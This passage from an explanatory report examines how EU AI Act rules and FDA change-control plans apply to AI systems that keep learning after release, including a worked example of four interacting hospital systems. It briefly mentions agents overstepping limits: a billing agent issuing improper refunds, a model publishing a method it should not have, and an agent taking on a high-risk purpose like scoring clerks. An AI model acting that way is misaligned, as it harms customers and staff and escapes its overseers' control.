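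Restoring an old version does not undo what the agent has already done. Customers would keep their improper refunds, just as the contestants kept the method that OpenAI's model had published. A delay before such actions take effect would help more than a good backup.

### Keeping open-ended learners inside the company

Subramani and colleagues expect that if AI companies keep their least restricted learners for themselves and a few highly trusted partners, customers will get frequent snapshots, each replacing the last, with enough time between releases for thorough tests. The billing company would lose little if its agent could still learn between releases through notes.

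This would protect customers from an untested learner, but it wouldn't contain the learner. OpenAI was making limited internal use of its long-running model when it published its work. An internal agent may also have access to the company's code, its computing power and the training of its next models, so a failure there could be more serious than one in a billing department, and fewer outsiders would be able to notice it. Competition from open models could also end the arrangement.

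### European rules for systems that continue to learn

Lawmakers have written rules for some systems that change after release. The EU's AI Act sets its strictest rules for high-risk AI systems, including many used in medical devices, recruitment and critical infrastructure. Before release, the provider, usually the company that develops the system, must carry out a conformity assessment to show that the system meets requirements such as accuracy and human oversight.

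The provider needs a new assessment if a later change is a substantial modification, meaning that the provider did not plan for it in the initial assessment and it either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. For systems that continue to learn, Article 43 of the Act exempts changes that the provider determined in advance and described in the technical documentation. Recital 128, a passage explaining the law, adds that the provider must also have assessed those changes at the time of the initial assessment.

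Article 15 of the AI Act, as given in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), requires providers to eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs will influence a learning system's future inputs. Such a feedback loop could arise if a recruitment system learned from who got hired after managers followed its rankings, and so reinforced its early mistakes. The Act also requires a way for people to stop a high-risk system safely. A provider that finds its system no longer meets the requirements must correct, withdraw, disable or recall it.

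These duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed Article 15 and the duty to carry out the Article 43 assessment. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products under EU safety laws, such as medical devices. Most systems released before those dates will be covered only if their designs later change significantly. It is not obvious how this rule will apply to a system that changes a little every day.

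The Act generally exempts research and testing before release, but not tests in real-world conditions. It can also apply to a company that puts a system into service for its own use. A system that keeps learning while doing real high-risk work inside a company might therefore not be exempt, even if the company never sells it.

### A medical device with a plan for change

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also lets device manufacturers get approval for changes in advance. Its *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) advises them to describe the planned changes, the methods for developing, checking and introducing them, and their likely effects. The FDA reviews the plan as part of the device's marketing application, and the manufacturer can then make the planned changes without a new application for each. Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance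 on Predetermined Change Control Plans for AI-Enabled Device* (2024), a law firm's note on an earlier version of the guidance, suggests such plans may be particularly useful for devices designed to evolve.

CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a think tank paper with support or input from companies including Apple and Microsoft, gives the example of a hospital using four AI systems, each from a different company. System A estimates each patient's risk before surgery. System B uses the estimate when advising on anaesthetic doses. System C monitors patients after surgery and raises an alarm sooner for those A classified as high-risk. System D uses C's output to help allocate beds.

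Suppose A's provider has an approved plan to recalibrate it on recent patients. The plan specifies the data, requires the new version to be at least as accurate as the old one for every age group, and includes an estimate of how many scores will change. The old version overestimated the risk for elderly patients and put 300 out of 1,000 in the high-risk class. The new version puts 200 in that class and passes every test in the plan.

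The other 100 patients now get C's looser alarm settings. Say six of them deteriorate after surgery, and C catches 90% of such cases in time with tight settings but only 70% with loose ones. On average, the hospital will miss 1.8 of the six instead of 0.6. A has become more accurate, and C itself, which its provider tested with the old scores, has not changed. But the combination has become more dangerous for these patients.

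CERRE concludes that A's update would probably not count as a substantial modification on its own. A better plan would include testing all four systems with the new scores. The four companies would have to cooperate, and A's provider may not know every system that uses its estimates.

### Why open-ended agents fit these plans poorly

The hospital's risk score has one purpose and one kind of output, so its provider can describe most changes in advance. The billing agent writes code, answers customers, issues refunds and makes its own tools. Much of the reason for letting it learn is that nobody can predict in August what it will need to know in November.

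If a provider wrote a very broad plan, such as one allowing the agent to learn anything that improves its billing work, regulators would have little to check. In Usama and Qadir's terms, a region that includes every input has zero leakage by definition. A narrow plan would be easier to check but would rule out much of the learning that makes the agent useful.

CERRE points out that general-purpose systems usually lack an initial conformity assessment that defines their purpose, so there is no assessed baseline to compare a change with. An agent might also take on a high-risk purpose by itself. If the billing agent started scoring clerks to find the source of errors, and managers used the scores to decide promotions, it would be doing work that the AI Act treats as high-risk, even though nobody had deployed it for that purpose. CERRE thinks the current rule on changes of purpose does not suit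 such cases because it assumes that a person or company decided on the change.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amends the Act, includes agentic AI in a list of technologies that assessment bodies can apply to cover. But the list does not provide a method for assessing agents, and a billing agent that only handled invoices would probably not be high-risk anyway.

Such plans could still work for parts of an agent. The billing company could let its agent update notes on tax rates every day, require a person to approve any new script that moves money, and forbid any change to the refund rule. It could enforce the refund rule in the payment software, so that an unapproved refund would fail regardless of what the agent had learned.
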